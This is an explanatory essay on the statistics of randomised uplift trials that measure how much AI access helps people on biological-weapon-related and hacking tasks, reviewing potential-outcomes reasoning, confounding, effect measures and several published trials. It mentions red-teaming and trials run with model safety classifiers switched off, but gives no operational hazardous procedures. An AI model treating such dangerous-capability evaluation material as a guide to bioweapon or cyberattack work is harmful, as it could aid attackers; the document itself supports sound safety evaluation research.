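# Randomised Trials of AI Assistance on Hazardous Tasks: What Causal Claims They Support

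## What is a randomised uplift trial, and what does it estimate?

A randomised uplift trial is an experiment that estimates how much better people perform a task with access to an AI system than the same people would have performed it without access. Researchers recruit participants, assign each one at random to work with the AI (the AI arm) or without it (the control arm), give both arms the same task and compare the results. Some of these trials use tasks related to biological weapons or hacking, because AI developers' safety policies often depend on whether a model would make a dangerous person more capable.

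Uplift is the change in human performance that access to AI causes, relative to a stated alternative such as the internet alone. The change can be zero or negative, which is one reason researchers disagree about the term. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 researchers with experience of uplift trials. They keep the label "human uplift study" because it is established in policy circles, but they call it a misnomer because some of the studies find no improvement. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) prefers "treatment effect", which doesn't imply a direction, and lists the different ways organisations use "uplift". The research organisation RAND uses it for any gain in human performance from AI access. The UK's AI Safety Institute uses it in relation to bad actors and harmful tasks. OpenAI has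 used it for the improvement of one model version over another, rather than for a change in human performance.

The loose meaning of "uplift" matters once a company bases a decision on the term. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) faults one developer for setting its danger thresholds at "material uplift" without specifying how much uplift is material. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) defines uplift as a statistically significant increase of meaningful size over what public tools allow.

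### Why testing the model is not enough

Most AI evaluations test a model without a user. A benchmark, for example, is a fixed set of questions that a model answers alone, and its score can be a poor guide to how much the model helps a person. The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 troubleshooting questions about laboratory work. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, recent models alone scored 55% to 61% on it, while novices using language models scored 28%. These figures may not come from the same models, so the gap is only suggestive. The 28% is also not uplift, because measuring uplift would require subtracting the score of similar novices without a model. The 22% that human experts averaged can't be used for this, since experts are a different group of people.

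In red-teaming, human testers try to draw dangerous output from a model. A success proves that the model can produce such output and that someone could obtain it. Gupta and colleagues value the method for that, but they point out that by itself it gives no stable basis for judging whether access helps non-experts in general, relative to a baseline. For example, a tester may spend hours extracting advice that a search engine would have given in minutes.

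### Potential outcomes

Statisticians make "the same people" precise with a notation that Jerzy Neyman introduced in 1923. Each participant has two potential outcomes: Y(1), the result they would get with AI, and Y(0), the result they would get without it. For a task that people either complete or fail, each outcome is 1 for success or 0 for failure. The effect of AI on that person is Y(1) − Y(0). A trial reveals only one of the two outcomes for each person, so an individual effect "can never be seen", as *Extending the sufficient component cause model* puts it.

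An average over a group is a more modest target. The average treatment effect is

E[Y(1) − Y(0)]

where E stands for the mean over a stated group of people. With a pass-or-fail task everyone belongs to one of four types. Here is an invented group of 100:

| Type | People | Y(1) | Y(0) | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds either way | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Succeeds only with AI | 15 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
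| Succeeds only without AI | 5 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Fails either way | 75 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With AI, 20 of the 100 would succeed; without it, 10 would. The average treatment effect is 10 percentage points. (A group in which AI rescued ten people and harmed nobody would give the same average.)

### What random assignment removes

Suppose researchers skip the lottery and compare people who already use AI with people who do not. Let Z be 1 for users and 0 for non-users, and read the vertical bar as "among people with". The difference they observe splits into two parts:

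E[Y | Z=1] − E[Y | Z=0] = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | Z=1] + {E[Y(0) | Z=1] − E[Y(0) | Z=0]}

The term before the curly brackets is the effect of AI on its users. The bracketed term is the gap there would have been between the two groups if nobody had used AI, and it can be large. Suppose trained people succeed 30% of the time and untrained people 5%, and AI has no effect on either. If 80% of users are trained but only 20% of non-users are, users succeed 25% of the time and non-users 10%, a 15-point gap that comes entirely from the difference in training.

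The bias can also hide a benefit. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), a university textbook, gives an example from old data on kidney stones. Open surgery succeeded more often than a less invasive puncture for both small stones (93% against 87%) and large ones (73% against 69%). But its overall success rate was lower (78% against 83%), because doctors had sent most of the large stones, which were harder to treat, to surgery.

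A hacking contest called NeuroGrid has the same problem. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* (2026) reports that, among teams that attempted at least one challenge, about 73% of those using AI agents solved one, against 46% of human-only teams. The article describes the data as "controlled", but teams registered as one kind or the other and were not randomly assigned. People who can connect an AI agent to a hacking platform may well know more than the average entrant, or they may know less and have brought the agent for that reason. The 27-point gap combines the effect of AI with any earlier differences between the teams, and the success rates alone are not enough to separate the two.

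Random assignment breaks the connection between the person and the treatment. If a coin decides who gets AI, Z is independent of both potential outcomes, so the AI arm's expected result is E[Y(1)] for the whole group and the control arm's is E[Y(0)]. Hence

E[Y | Z=1] − E[Y | Z=0] = E[Y(1) − Y(0)]

and the bracketed term has vanished. The textbook demonstrates this with a simulation of 500 patients whom a treatment harms on average, by about half a unit. A doctor with perfect foresight, who treats exactly the patients who will not lose by it, produces data in which treated patients come out 2.17 units ahead. A doctor who flips a coin gets −0.55, close to the truth. The bias disappears on average over all the ways the coins might have fallen; in any single trial, luck can still put more of the able people in one arm.

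### Two jobs that skill does

In the example of trained and untrained users, skill was a confounder because it influenced both who had AI and how well people performed. The older definition of a confounder, a trait associated with both exposure and outcome, is too loose, because adjusting for some such traits creates bias. *On the definition of a confounder* (VanderWeele and Shpitser, 2013) instead defines it as a trait, fixed before the exposure, that belongs to some minimal set of traits that removes the bias when held constant. Under random assignment, skill no longer influences who gets AI, so it is not a confounder, whether or not anyone measured it.

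Skill can also be an effect modifier, meaning that the size of the AI effect depends on it. Randomisation does not remove this dependence, so a trial's average effect is correct for its own mix of participants but can differ for another mix. Suppose AI adds 4 percentage points to the success rate of untrained people and 28 to that of trained people. A trial with three untrained participants for every trained one would have an average effect of 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 28 = 10 points, while a trial with equal numbers of each would have an average effect of 16 points.

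Confounders are easily confused with effect modifiers. Paskov and colleagues warn that skill in using AI, if it is unevenly distributed within a study, "may act as a confounder". In a properly randomised trial, any such imbalance arises by chance, and statisticians treat it differently from systematic bias. The skill would still be an effect modifier even if it were evenly distributed.

### Access to AI, compared with what?

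An estimand is the exact quantity a trial is designed to estimate. To define it, researchers specify the people, the comparison, the outcome and the summary measure. They need to do this before they see the data, because otherwise they can end up choosing whichever version looks most interesting.

Hazard trials usually compare access to AI plus the internet with access to the internet alone. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, a pilot with ten staff of Los Alamos National Laboratory. In the invented group from earlier, 10% succeed with the internet alone and 20% with AI as well. Suppose that 2% would succeed with neither and 14% with AI but no internet. AI then raises the success rate by 12 percentage points when people have no internet, and by 10 when they do. For most threats the second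 figure is the relevant one, because a would-be attacker already has a search engine. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI evaluations, notes that search engines increasingly have AI built in, so "internet alone" may now include some of the treatment.

Access to AI also differs from use, because some people assigned access will ignore it. If half of the AI arm never opens the model, and unused access changes nothing, then the 10-point average effect came entirely from the other half, for whom the effect averaged 20 points. Making the model available therefore had an average effect of 10 points across the whole arm, while using it had an average effect of 20 points among those who did. Comparing users with non-users within the AI arm would estimate neither effect, because people chose whether to use the model and the two groups may differ in other ways.

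The outcome must be defined with the same care. Romero-Severson and colleagues complain that uplift "is not well defined", and they use "real uplift" only for improved practical competence in the laboratory, not for better knowledge or a better written plan. They want researchers to derive the outcome from an explicit account of the attacker, including their motives and resources.

One study can have several estimands. Gupta and colleagues separate "generative" uplift, where a model helps someone write an attack plan from scratch, from "revisionist" uplift, where it helps improve an existing plan. They estimate generative uplift by comparing people who had the model on the first day with people who had only public tools. They estimate revisionist uplift by comparing one group's first-day plans, written without the model, with the same people's second-day plans, revised with it. This second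 comparison doesn't isolate the model's effect, because second drafts are often better than first drafts and no group revised its plans without the model. The estimate therefore includes any improvement that people would have made by revising without the model.

### Three ways to state one result

In a hypothetical trial, 10% of the control arm and 20% of the AI arm complete the task. We call these success rates p0 and p1.

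- Risk difference: p1 − p0 = 0.20 − 0.10 = 10 percentage points.
- Risk ratio: p1 / p0 = 0.20 / 0.10 = 2.
- Odds ratio: [p1 / (1 − p1)] / [p0 / (1 − p0)] = 0.25 / 0.111 = 2.25.

The term "risk" comes from epidemiology, where the outcome is usually a disease. The measures always agree on direction, so a difference above zero goes with ratios above one, but they can differ greatly in size. A rise from 1% to 2% and a rise from 40% to 80% both have a risk ratio of 2, but the first has a difference of 1 percentage point and an odds ratio of 2.02, while the second has a difference of 40 points and an odds ratio of 6. An odds ratio can safely be read as "times more likely" only when success is rare in both arms.

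The odds ratio can also change when an analyst splits the sample into groups, even without confounding, as VanderWeele and Shpitser mention. Suppose AI raises the success rate from 20% to 50% among untrained people and from 50% to 80% among trained people. The odds ratio is 4 in each group. If the groups are the same size, the pooled success rate rises from 35% to 65%, which gives an odds ratio of 3.45. The risk difference is 30 percentage points in each group and in the pooled sample.

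The choice of measure also affects who appears to gain most. If AI takes novices from 2% to 6% and experts from 40% to 60%, novices gain more by ratio (3 against 1.5) but experts gain more in percentage points (20 against 4). In the NeuroGrid contest, the AI teams' advantage in solve rate fell from 3.2 times among all participants to 1.69 times among the top 5%. The contest was not randomised, but even if it had been, the smaller ratio would not establish that AI added fewer solved challenges at the top. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) raises a similar concern that states and well-resourced groups may get little relative uplift because they start from a high base, yet a modest improvement could matter more in absolute terms.

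### Assumptions and kinds of validity

The derivation relied on assumptions that are not explicit in the notation. Writing a single Y(1) for each person assumes that "with AI" refers to one treatment. If the developer updates the model halfway through a trial, early and late participants receive different treatments. The notation also assumes that one participant's assignment does not affect another's result, which is false if a control participant picks up tips from a friend in the AI arm.

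Researchers must also observe an outcome for everyone. NeuroGrid's percentages cover 120 of 156 registered AI teams and 958 of 1,337 human teams, because the analysis left out teams that attempted nothing. Counting these teams as failures lowers the AI figure from 73% to roughly 56% and the human figure from 46% to roughly 33%.

Methodologists group the ways a trial can mislead by the kind of validity they threaten. Internal validity is the extent to which the difference between the arms reflects an effect of AI on the people in the trial. Construct validity is the extent to which the task, the AI condition and the control condition represent what the researchers mean to study. It can be in doubt when a harmless laboratory exercise is used in place of a dangerous one. External validity is the extent to which the effect holds for other people, tasks, settings and models.

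Random assignment supports only internal validity. Whether a result extends to a wider population depends on how participants entered the sample. Paskov and colleagues observe that in misuse studies the people of greatest interest are often impossible to recruit. Researchers instead recruit students, professionals or domain experts, whose motives and constraints differ from an attacker's.

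## What have trials on biology and cyber tasks found?

Few published trials have randomly assigned people to do hazardous tasks with or without AI. In the largest such trial in a physical laboratory, AI did not significantly improve the main outcome. In a study of biology problems done on a computer, the gain was large, but only some of the assignments were random. In the only sizeable randomised trial on cybersecurity, the gain was not significant.

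### Laboratory work

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports a trial that the research nonprofit Active Site ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. Its 153 participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The trial excluded anyone with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. The participants were novices only in a relative sense, since most were undergraduates, half came from a biological field, and another third came from some other branch of science or engineering.

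An independent statistician randomly assigned participants to the two arms, dividing the morning and afternoon groups separately. The program used random numbers from a public source run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The team had registered in advance the time from which it would take the numbers, so nobody could repeat the draw until a convenient split came up. The AI arm had 77 people and the control arm had 76.

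Both arms could use search engines, videos, databases and online textbooks. The team blocked the control arm from using language models, including the AI summaries in search results. The AI arm could also use any current model from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with the safety classifiers (filters that catch dangerous requests) switched off. These initially included o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. The AI arm also got GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 after they came out in August, so the treatment was access to a changing set of mid-2025 models.

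Participants received a goal for each of five tasks but no instructions on how to reach it. Three of the tasks (cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production) formed a "core sequence" that used harmless materials to model the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome, which the team registered before the trial began, was completing all three. Staff scored the samples without knowing which arm each came from. The team lowered the pass mark for virus production after the trial ended, but before the analysts knew who had been in which arm, so it could not have chosen the mark to favour one arm.

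Four of the 77 people in the AI arm completed the core sequence (5.2%), against five of the 76 in the control arm (6.6%). The risk difference is −1.4 percentage points and the risk ratio is 0.79. The ratio's 95% confidence interval is 0.24 to 2.62, which is roughly the range of values that fit the data. If AI made no difference, a result at least this favourable to AI would occur 76% of the time.

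| Task | AI arm | Control arm | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting (warm-up) | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| RNA quantification (extension) | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

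Every interval includes 1, the value for no effect. Cell culture comes closest to a clear result, with 68.8% of the AI arm succeeding against 55.3% of the control arm. If AI had no effect, a gap at least that large in its favour would arise by chance about 6% of the time. The team tested several tasks without adjusting for this, so that result alone is not strong evidence. But there are other signs of a benefit on this task, since the AI arm succeeded about six days sooner on average, counted over the length of the trial, and needed a median of three attempts rather than four.

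The AI arm was ahead on two of the three core tasks but behind on completing all three. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers, points out that when only about 6% of people finish, one or two lucky participants can swing the result. Two more finishers in the AI arm would have moved the ratio from 0.79 to 1.18.

The summary also calculates the chance of finishing the sequence by multiplying the chances of passing each task. This is valid only if the chance for each later task is measured among people who passed the earlier ones. Multiplying the overall rates gives about 1% for the control arm and 2% for the AI arm, but 7% of the control arm and 5% of the AI arm finished. Success was evidently concentrated in the same few people, partly because participants had to pass cell culture before they could attempt virus production.

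Hong and colleagues warn against firm conclusions about single tasks because participants chose what to work on and some tasks opened only after others. I think the warning is right about skill but too broad about the effect of access to AI. The percentages count everyone in each arm, including people who never attempted the task, so comparing them still estimates how much access changes the chance of completing, say, virus production within eight weeks. The comparison can't separate being better at virus production from being more likely to get as far as trying it.

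Because the data were sparse, the team decided after seeing the results to fit a Bayesian model to all five tasks together, which makes this a post-hoc analysis. A Bayesian model starts with loose assumptions about which effects are plausible and updates them with the data. This one also allowed for differences in participants' ability and pulled the estimate for each task towards the average of the rest. For a "typical" task of this kind, the estimated risk ratio was 1.42, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. (If the model is right, the true value lies in that interval with 95% probability.) The estimated probability that the ratio is above 1 was about 86%.

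This pooled figure of 1.4 does not describe the core sequence. For the core sequence, the same model gave 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35, even though the raw ratio was 0.79. The estimate rises above 1 because the AI arm did better on other tasks. Borrowing strength in this way is sensible if AI helps about equally everywhere. It would mislead if AI helps people grow cells and does nothing for cloning, which is what the raw rates hint at, and five tasks are too few to settle the matter. (The upper limit of 2.62 appears in both the raw interval for the core sequence and the pooled interval for a typical task. That is a coincidence.)

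The evidence that AI helped is stronger for partial progress. The team divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI arm than of the control arm reached each step except the final one in cloning. Active Site's own summary counts 16 steps out of 17, apparently because it groups them differently. Both counts overstate the strength of the evidence, because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the early ones, and the same 153 people appear in every task. A separate model avoids the first problem by using only the furthest step each person reached. Under that model, the probability that AI helped is between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

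The preregistered halfway marks show a similar but weaker pattern. In cell culture, 75% of the AI arm reached the mark, compared with about 65% of the control arm. In virus production, 13% of each arm reached it. AI probably helped more people start and get further, but its effect on how many finished is much less certain.

The result surprised subject experts and experienced forecasters, who had predicted in a companion survey that 27% of the AI arm and 12% of the control arm would complete the sequence. Because so few participants completed it, the trial also had less statistical power than planned. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, as they would in a real project, and they did the tasks as separate exercises instead of carrying one piece of work from start to finish.

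Romero-Severson and colleagues had tried the same comparison on a much smaller scale at Los Alamos. They randomly assigned ten volunteers who had never worked in a wet lab to two arms of five. The task was a routine three-day bacterial engineering procedure, and the AI arm had OpenAI's o1 model.

On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI finished all three days, compared with one of the five without it. Most of the difference arose on the second day, which three of five people passed with AI and one of four passed without it. People who failed could try again, and by the end four of the five with AI had succeeded. The paper reports a final total of three of five for those without AI, but its counts add up to two, with one success on the first attempt and one on the second.

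A pilot this small can't separate the effect of AI from chance. Suppose four of the ten volunteers would have finished the first attempt whichever arm they were in. A random split would put at least three of those four in the AI arm 26% of the time. Experts also stepped in when participants got stuck, sometimes by helping them write another prompt, so the AI arm had AI plus some coaching in how to use it. The researchers do not claim a significant effect, and they recommend that such studies focus on recording how people succeed or fail.

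No public wet-lab trial has tested what novices can do with a 2026 model. The September 2026 review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* still relies on the 153-person trial for its evidence on laboratory tasks.

### Biology problems on a computer

The results look very different when the task is to answer a question. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biology problems and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. Most of the researchers worked at the data company Scale AI or the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. In the AI condition, participants could use several models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. In the control condition, they had web search with its AI features turned off.

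The 4.16 in the headline result, that novices with AI were "4.16× more accurate", is an odds ratio, with a 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87. Adjusted accuracy was about 5% without AI and a little over 17% with it, so participants with AI were roughly three and a half times as likely to be right, a gain of 12 or 13 percentage points. Starting from 5%, the ends of the interval correspond to accuracies of about 12% and 27% with AI. The effect is large by any of these measures, but participants with AI still got most answers wrong. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* has since repeated the phrase "4.16 times more accurate" as if it were a ratio of accuracies.

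The study had 57 participants in two groups and used random assignment in only one. Ten people without a science or engineering background worked through the six sets of shorter questions, following a fixed rule that alternated tasks with and without AI. The other 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, did the coding and long-form tasks. Zhang and colleagues randomly assigned them a task and whether to do it with or without AI, and each typically did one task.

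Alternation lets each person serve as their own comparison, so stable differences in ability largely cancel out. But participants picked their tasks from a shared sheet that showed the starting condition, so they could know which condition was coming, and something they learned with AI on one question could help on the next question without it. I see no obvious reason why either problem would produce an effect this large. Still, without random assignment, the case that the comparison is fair depends on the details of the procedure.

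The number of answers can also make the study look larger than it is. The six sets of shorter questions had 206 questions in total, most of which were meant to be answered by two people each. That comes to nearly 400 answers from ten people, or about 39 per person. Answers from one person tend to resemble each other, so they provide less information about novices in general than the same number of answers from different people would. For one set, Humanity's Last Exam, the plan had only one person per question, so people in the two conditions answered different questions.

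Participants did better with AI in most of the separate sets. On the Virology Capabilities Test, they scored 28% with AI, the figure quoted earlier for novices, and 5% without it. On a similar test about human pathogens, they scored 41% with AI and 10% without. The widest gap was on a coding task about DNA fragments, at 78% with AI and 17% without. On another coding task in the same set, nobody scored in either condition.

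The exception was a long virology problem on which the control group did slightly better (58% against 53%). The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper at the start. They suggest that participants therefore mainly had to read rather than search for information, which left less for AI to help with. The instructions mistakenly left out a required part of the question, which makes the result harder to interpret, but the explanation is plausible.

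Novices with AI also beat expert scores on three of the four sets with expert scores available. But the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to an hour and a half. The comparison shows that novices with AI can outscore experts who have much less time. It can't show that AI closes the gap in expertise, because expertise was not randomly assigned and the two groups had different time limits.

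### Written attack plans

Some studies fall between a quiz and a laboratory experiment: participants write a plan for an attack, and specialists grade it. Two such studies from 2024 shaped the early debate. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* randomly assigned 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, within each group, to use the internet alone or with GPT-4. On a ten-point scale, average accuracy scores were higher with GPT-4 by 0.88 points for the biologists and 0.25 for the students. Completeness scores were higher by 0.82 and 0.41 points, respectively. None of these differences was statistically significant.

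RAND's *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* compared plans from 36 people with varied backgrounds. Plans made with access to one model scored slightly lower than those made without a model, and plans made with access to another scored slightly higher, but again neither difference was significant. RAND's participants used models with their public safeguards in place and ran into refusals, whereas OpenAI supplied a research version that refused less. RAND's null result therefore concerns what people could get out of a safeguarded product, while OpenAI's is closer to a measure of what the underlying model could contribute.

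Later planning trials, which Anthropic ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and then on Claude Opus 4, in May 2025, have found more uplift. Zhang and colleagues say the trials showed notable uplift in planning how to acquire a biological weapon, which contributed to Anthropic's decision to release Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. They add that earlier uplift studies had very few participants, sometimes only eight to ten. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that models without safeguards gave substantial help on stand-ins for acquiring a bioweapon in one recent study, while earlier studies found small or no effects, mostly insignificant. It attributes part of the difference to small and perhaps unrepresentative samples and to the rapid improvement of models.

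The same kind of trial has also been run with experts. In Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026), biologists with doctorates reportedly scored 0.64 with a model and 0.37 with the internet alone, though even the best plans were not fully workable. These scores are evidence about planning, and the laboratory trial is a reason to be cautious about assuming that the person who wrote a plan could carry it out.

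### Cyber tasks

There is less public evidence from randomised trials in cybersecurity than in biology. The main source is RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*. The UK AI Security Institute commissioned the study, which RAND describes as a randomised controlled trial. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 participants in several skill tiers attempted challenges in network operations, operating system exploitation, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Half of them had AI tools.

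*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND publication, reports that participants in the trial generally struggled even with AI, that the uplift was statistically insignificant, and that people almost never succeeded on the harder challenges. Because successes were so rare, the trial provides limited evidence about AI's effect on those challenges. If 1% of people can solve a problem, an arm of about 78 people will usually contain one success or none, so AI could double the success rate to 2% without producing a detectable difference.

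The same researchers argue that AI agents available in April 2026 put offensive hacking within reach of people without special expertise. To support this, they compared agents' performance with that of humans, which is a different design from an uplift trial. If an agent can complete an attack with almost no guidance, its own success rate may be a fair guide to what a novice could do with it. Even then, researchers would need to test whether novices can direct it.

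Other cyber studies also fall short of random assignment. For CyberSecEval 3 (2024), Meta had volunteers attempt one hacking challenge with only the internet, then a different one with both the internet and its Llama 3 model, and found no significant improvement. Because everyone used the model second, any effect it had cannot be separated from the effects of practice, tiredness and the difference between the two challenges. The NeuroGrid contest described earlier was far larger but also not randomised.

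### Do the laboratory and computer results conflict?

Taken alone, the headline results suggest both that AI multiplies a novice's ability by four and that it does nothing. The studies differ in their tasks, their criteria for success and how well people did without AI. Weak models do not explain the laboratory result, since both studies used much the same generation of models. Safeguards do not explain it either, because the classifiers were switched off in the laboratory trial.

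The difference in task is the most obvious explanation, but it can't be the whole one. When a model gets a multiple-choice question right, the participant only has to copy the answer. In a laboratory, the participant has to turn an answer into a physical result, using unfamiliar equipment, and notice when something has gone wrong. Yet molecular cloning, which involves a lot of computer work, was the only task on which the AI arm did worse than the control arm. The models often gave participants wrong sequences and reagents for it, so some of the shortfall came from the advice itself.

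The studies also defined success differently. In the computer study, a participant could get credit for one correct answer after failing the previous ten questions. The laboratory trial's main result counted only participants who completed all three demanding tasks within eight weeks. When Hong and colleagues gave credit for partial progress in the laboratory trial, the AI arm looked better, as it had in the computer study.

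A high baseline limits how large the risk ratio can be. In cell culture, 55% of the control arm succeeded without AI, so the risk ratio could not have exceeded 1.8 even if everyone in the AI arm had succeeded. The two studies differ less in percentage points than in their headline results. The observed gain was 13.6 points in cell culture, though its interval includes zero, and 12 or 13 points in the computer study.

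Even so, AI probably had a smaller effect on completing the core laboratory sequence than on answering questions correctly. If it had multiplied the odds of completion by 4.16, as it did the odds of a correct answer, the control arm's 6.6% completion rate would correspond to about 23% in the AI arm, or some 17 people. Only four finished. The implied risk ratio of 3.4 also lies outside the trial's interval. The two results don't contradict each other, because they concern different outcomes.

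*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* concludes that uplift may be substantially greater for digital analysis than for physical work. I read the evidence the same way, but this conclusion comes from comparing two studies with different participants, and random assignment within each study does not make the studies comparable. A firmer test would give the same group of novices both kinds of task and randomly assign who had AI.

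### The trials side by side

| Study | People | Random assignment? | Comparison | Outcome and result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Yes | Mid-2025 models and internet, or internet alone | Core laboratory sequence: 5.2% with AI, 6.6% without |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | 10 staff without wet-lab experience | Yes | o1 and internet, or internet alone | Three-day laboratory task, first attempt: 3 of 5 with AI, 1 of 5 without |
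| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | For 47; the other 10 alternated by rule | Several 2025 models, or internet alone | Biology problems: over 17% correct with AI, about 5% without (odds ratio 4.16) |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 biologists and 50 students | Yes | GPT-4 and internet, or internet alone | Accuracy of attack plans, out of 10: up 0.88 for biologists and 0.25 for students, not significant |
| RAND, 2024 | 36 people of varied expertise | Unclear | One of two models, or internet alone | Grades of attack plans: no significant difference |
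| Anthropic, 2025 (Claude Opus 4) | Novices | Unclear | Claude Opus 4, or internet alone | Plans for acquiring a weapon: notable uplift |
| Anthropic, 2026 (Claude Mythos Preview) | Biologists with doctorates | Unclear | A model, or internet alone | Graded plans: reportedly 0.64 with AI, 0.37 without |
| RAND, for the UK AI Security Institute | 157 people in several skill tiers | Yes | AI tools, or none | Hacking challenges: no significant uplift |
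| Meta, 2024 | Volunteers | No; everyone used AI second | Llama 3 and internet, after internet alone | Hacking challenges: no significant improvement |
| NeuroGrid, in Help Net Security | 1,078 teams that attempted a challenge | No | AI-agent teams and human-only teams | Solved at least one challenge: about 73% with AI, 46% without |

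## Does randomisation take care of differences in participant skill?

When researchers say that randomisation "controls for" skill, they could mean any of three things. The first is that assignment is independent of skill, which is true by design because an expert and a beginner have the same chance of getting AI. The second is that the two arms are equally skilled, which is usually false in any single trial. The third is that the estimated effect would be right on average if researchers re-randomised the same people many times. This is also true, but researchers still don't know how far off the estimate from their one actual assignment is.

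### A trial of an AI that does nothing

Suppose ten people enter a trial. Four would succeed with or without AI, and six would fail either way, so the true effect is zero. Researchers split them at random into two arms of five, which can be done in 252 ways.

| Capable people in AI arm | Capable people in control arm | Gap in success rates | Number of splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | −80 points | 6 |
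| 1 | 3 | −40 points | 60 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 120 |
| 3 | 1 | +40 points | 60 |
| 4 | 0 | +80 points | 6 |

In 132 of the 252 splits (52%), the useless AI appears to raise or lower the success rate by at least 40 percentage points. The estimate is still unbiased, because the positive and negative gaps cancel and the average over all splits is exactly zero, which is the AI's true effect.

The fourth row is also the first-attempt result that Romero-Severson and colleagues saw in their Los Alamos pilot.

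The algebra in the first section, where the bracketed term vanished, was about averages over possible draws. In a single trial the term comes back:

observed gap = average effect in the AI arm + (share of the AI arm who would succeed without AI − share of the control arm who would)

Deaton and Cartwright (2018) derive a more general version of this equation in *Understanding and misunderstanding randomized controlled trials*. They stress that randomisation does not limit the size of the last term in any one trial.

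### How imbalance shrinks as trials grow

The last term does tend to be smaller in larger trials. If a share p of all N participants have some trait, and the arms have n1 and n0 people, the standard deviation of the gap between the arms is

√[ p(1 − p) × N/(N − 1) × (1/n1 + 1/n0) ]

The standard deviation is roughly the size of a typical gap. For a skill that 40% of participants have, the formula gives these values:

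| People per arm | Standard deviation of the imbalance | Chance that the arms differ by 10 points or more |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 33 points | 52% |
| 50 and 50 | 10 points | about 31% |
| 76 and 77 (the size of the Active Site trial) | 8 points | about 19% |
| 1,000 and 1,000 | 2 points | almost nil |

An imbalance in skill affects the result only to the extent that skill affects success. Suppose skilled people succeed 30% of the time and unskilled people 5%. If the share of skilled people is 8 percentage points higher in the AI arm, that arm's expected success rate will be 0.08 × 25 = 2 points higher even if the AI has no effect. That is a large difference in a trial where about 6% of people succeed.

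*The role of causal criteria in causal inferences* quotes the epidemiologist Sander Greenland as saying that researchers can make severe confounding as improbable as they like by enlarging the arms. But in *Seven myths of randomisation in clinical trials* (2011), the statistician Stephen Senn lists the belief that large trials are more balanced than small ones as an error. The two positions are compatible if they concern different quantities. As a trial grows from 153 people to 2,000, the typical imbalance falls from 8 percentage points of each arm to 2, but rises in headcount from about 6 people to about 22. The trial's margin of error shrinks at the same rate as the imbalance in percentage points, so although a larger trial is more precise, a chance imbalance in skill is just as likely to mislead a researcher who relies on the narrower margin.

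### Does a valid trial need balanced arms?

Deaton and Cartwright wrote their paper because they thought people trusted randomised trials too much. They criticise an evaluation manual from the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank, which says that a trial's estimate is the true impact because "we have eliminated all observed and unobserved factors" that might explain the difference. They call this false because it confuses balance over many hypothetical trials with balance in the actual one. An unbiased estimate can still be far from the truth, for example if it is too high half the time and too low the other half. Saint-Mont (2015), in *Randomization Does Not Help Much, Comparability Does*, goes further and argues that considerable imbalance is the rule in small and medium-sized samples, and the first table supports this for ten people.

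The philosopher John Worrall objects more broadly that people differ in indefinitely many ways, so even if imbalance on each trait is unlikely, the chance of imbalance on some trait "might for all anyone knows be high" (quoted in Senn, *Randomization, ratios and rationality*, 2012). He is right that small chances can add up. If twenty unrelated traits each had a 5% chance of being badly unbalanced, at least one would be badly unbalanced in about 64% of trials.

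For a pass-or-fail task, though, the number of traits matters much less than this suggests. If AI has no effect, a person's traits, known and unknown, matter only through whether that person succeeds. With arms of 76 and 77 people, the standard deviation of the gap in success rates therefore can't exceed about 8 percentage points, however many traits affect success. Deaton and Cartwright accept that only the net effect of causes other than the treatment has to balance. They add, correctly, that a single cause could dominate, such as one letter of DNA among three billion, but the same limit applies in that case.

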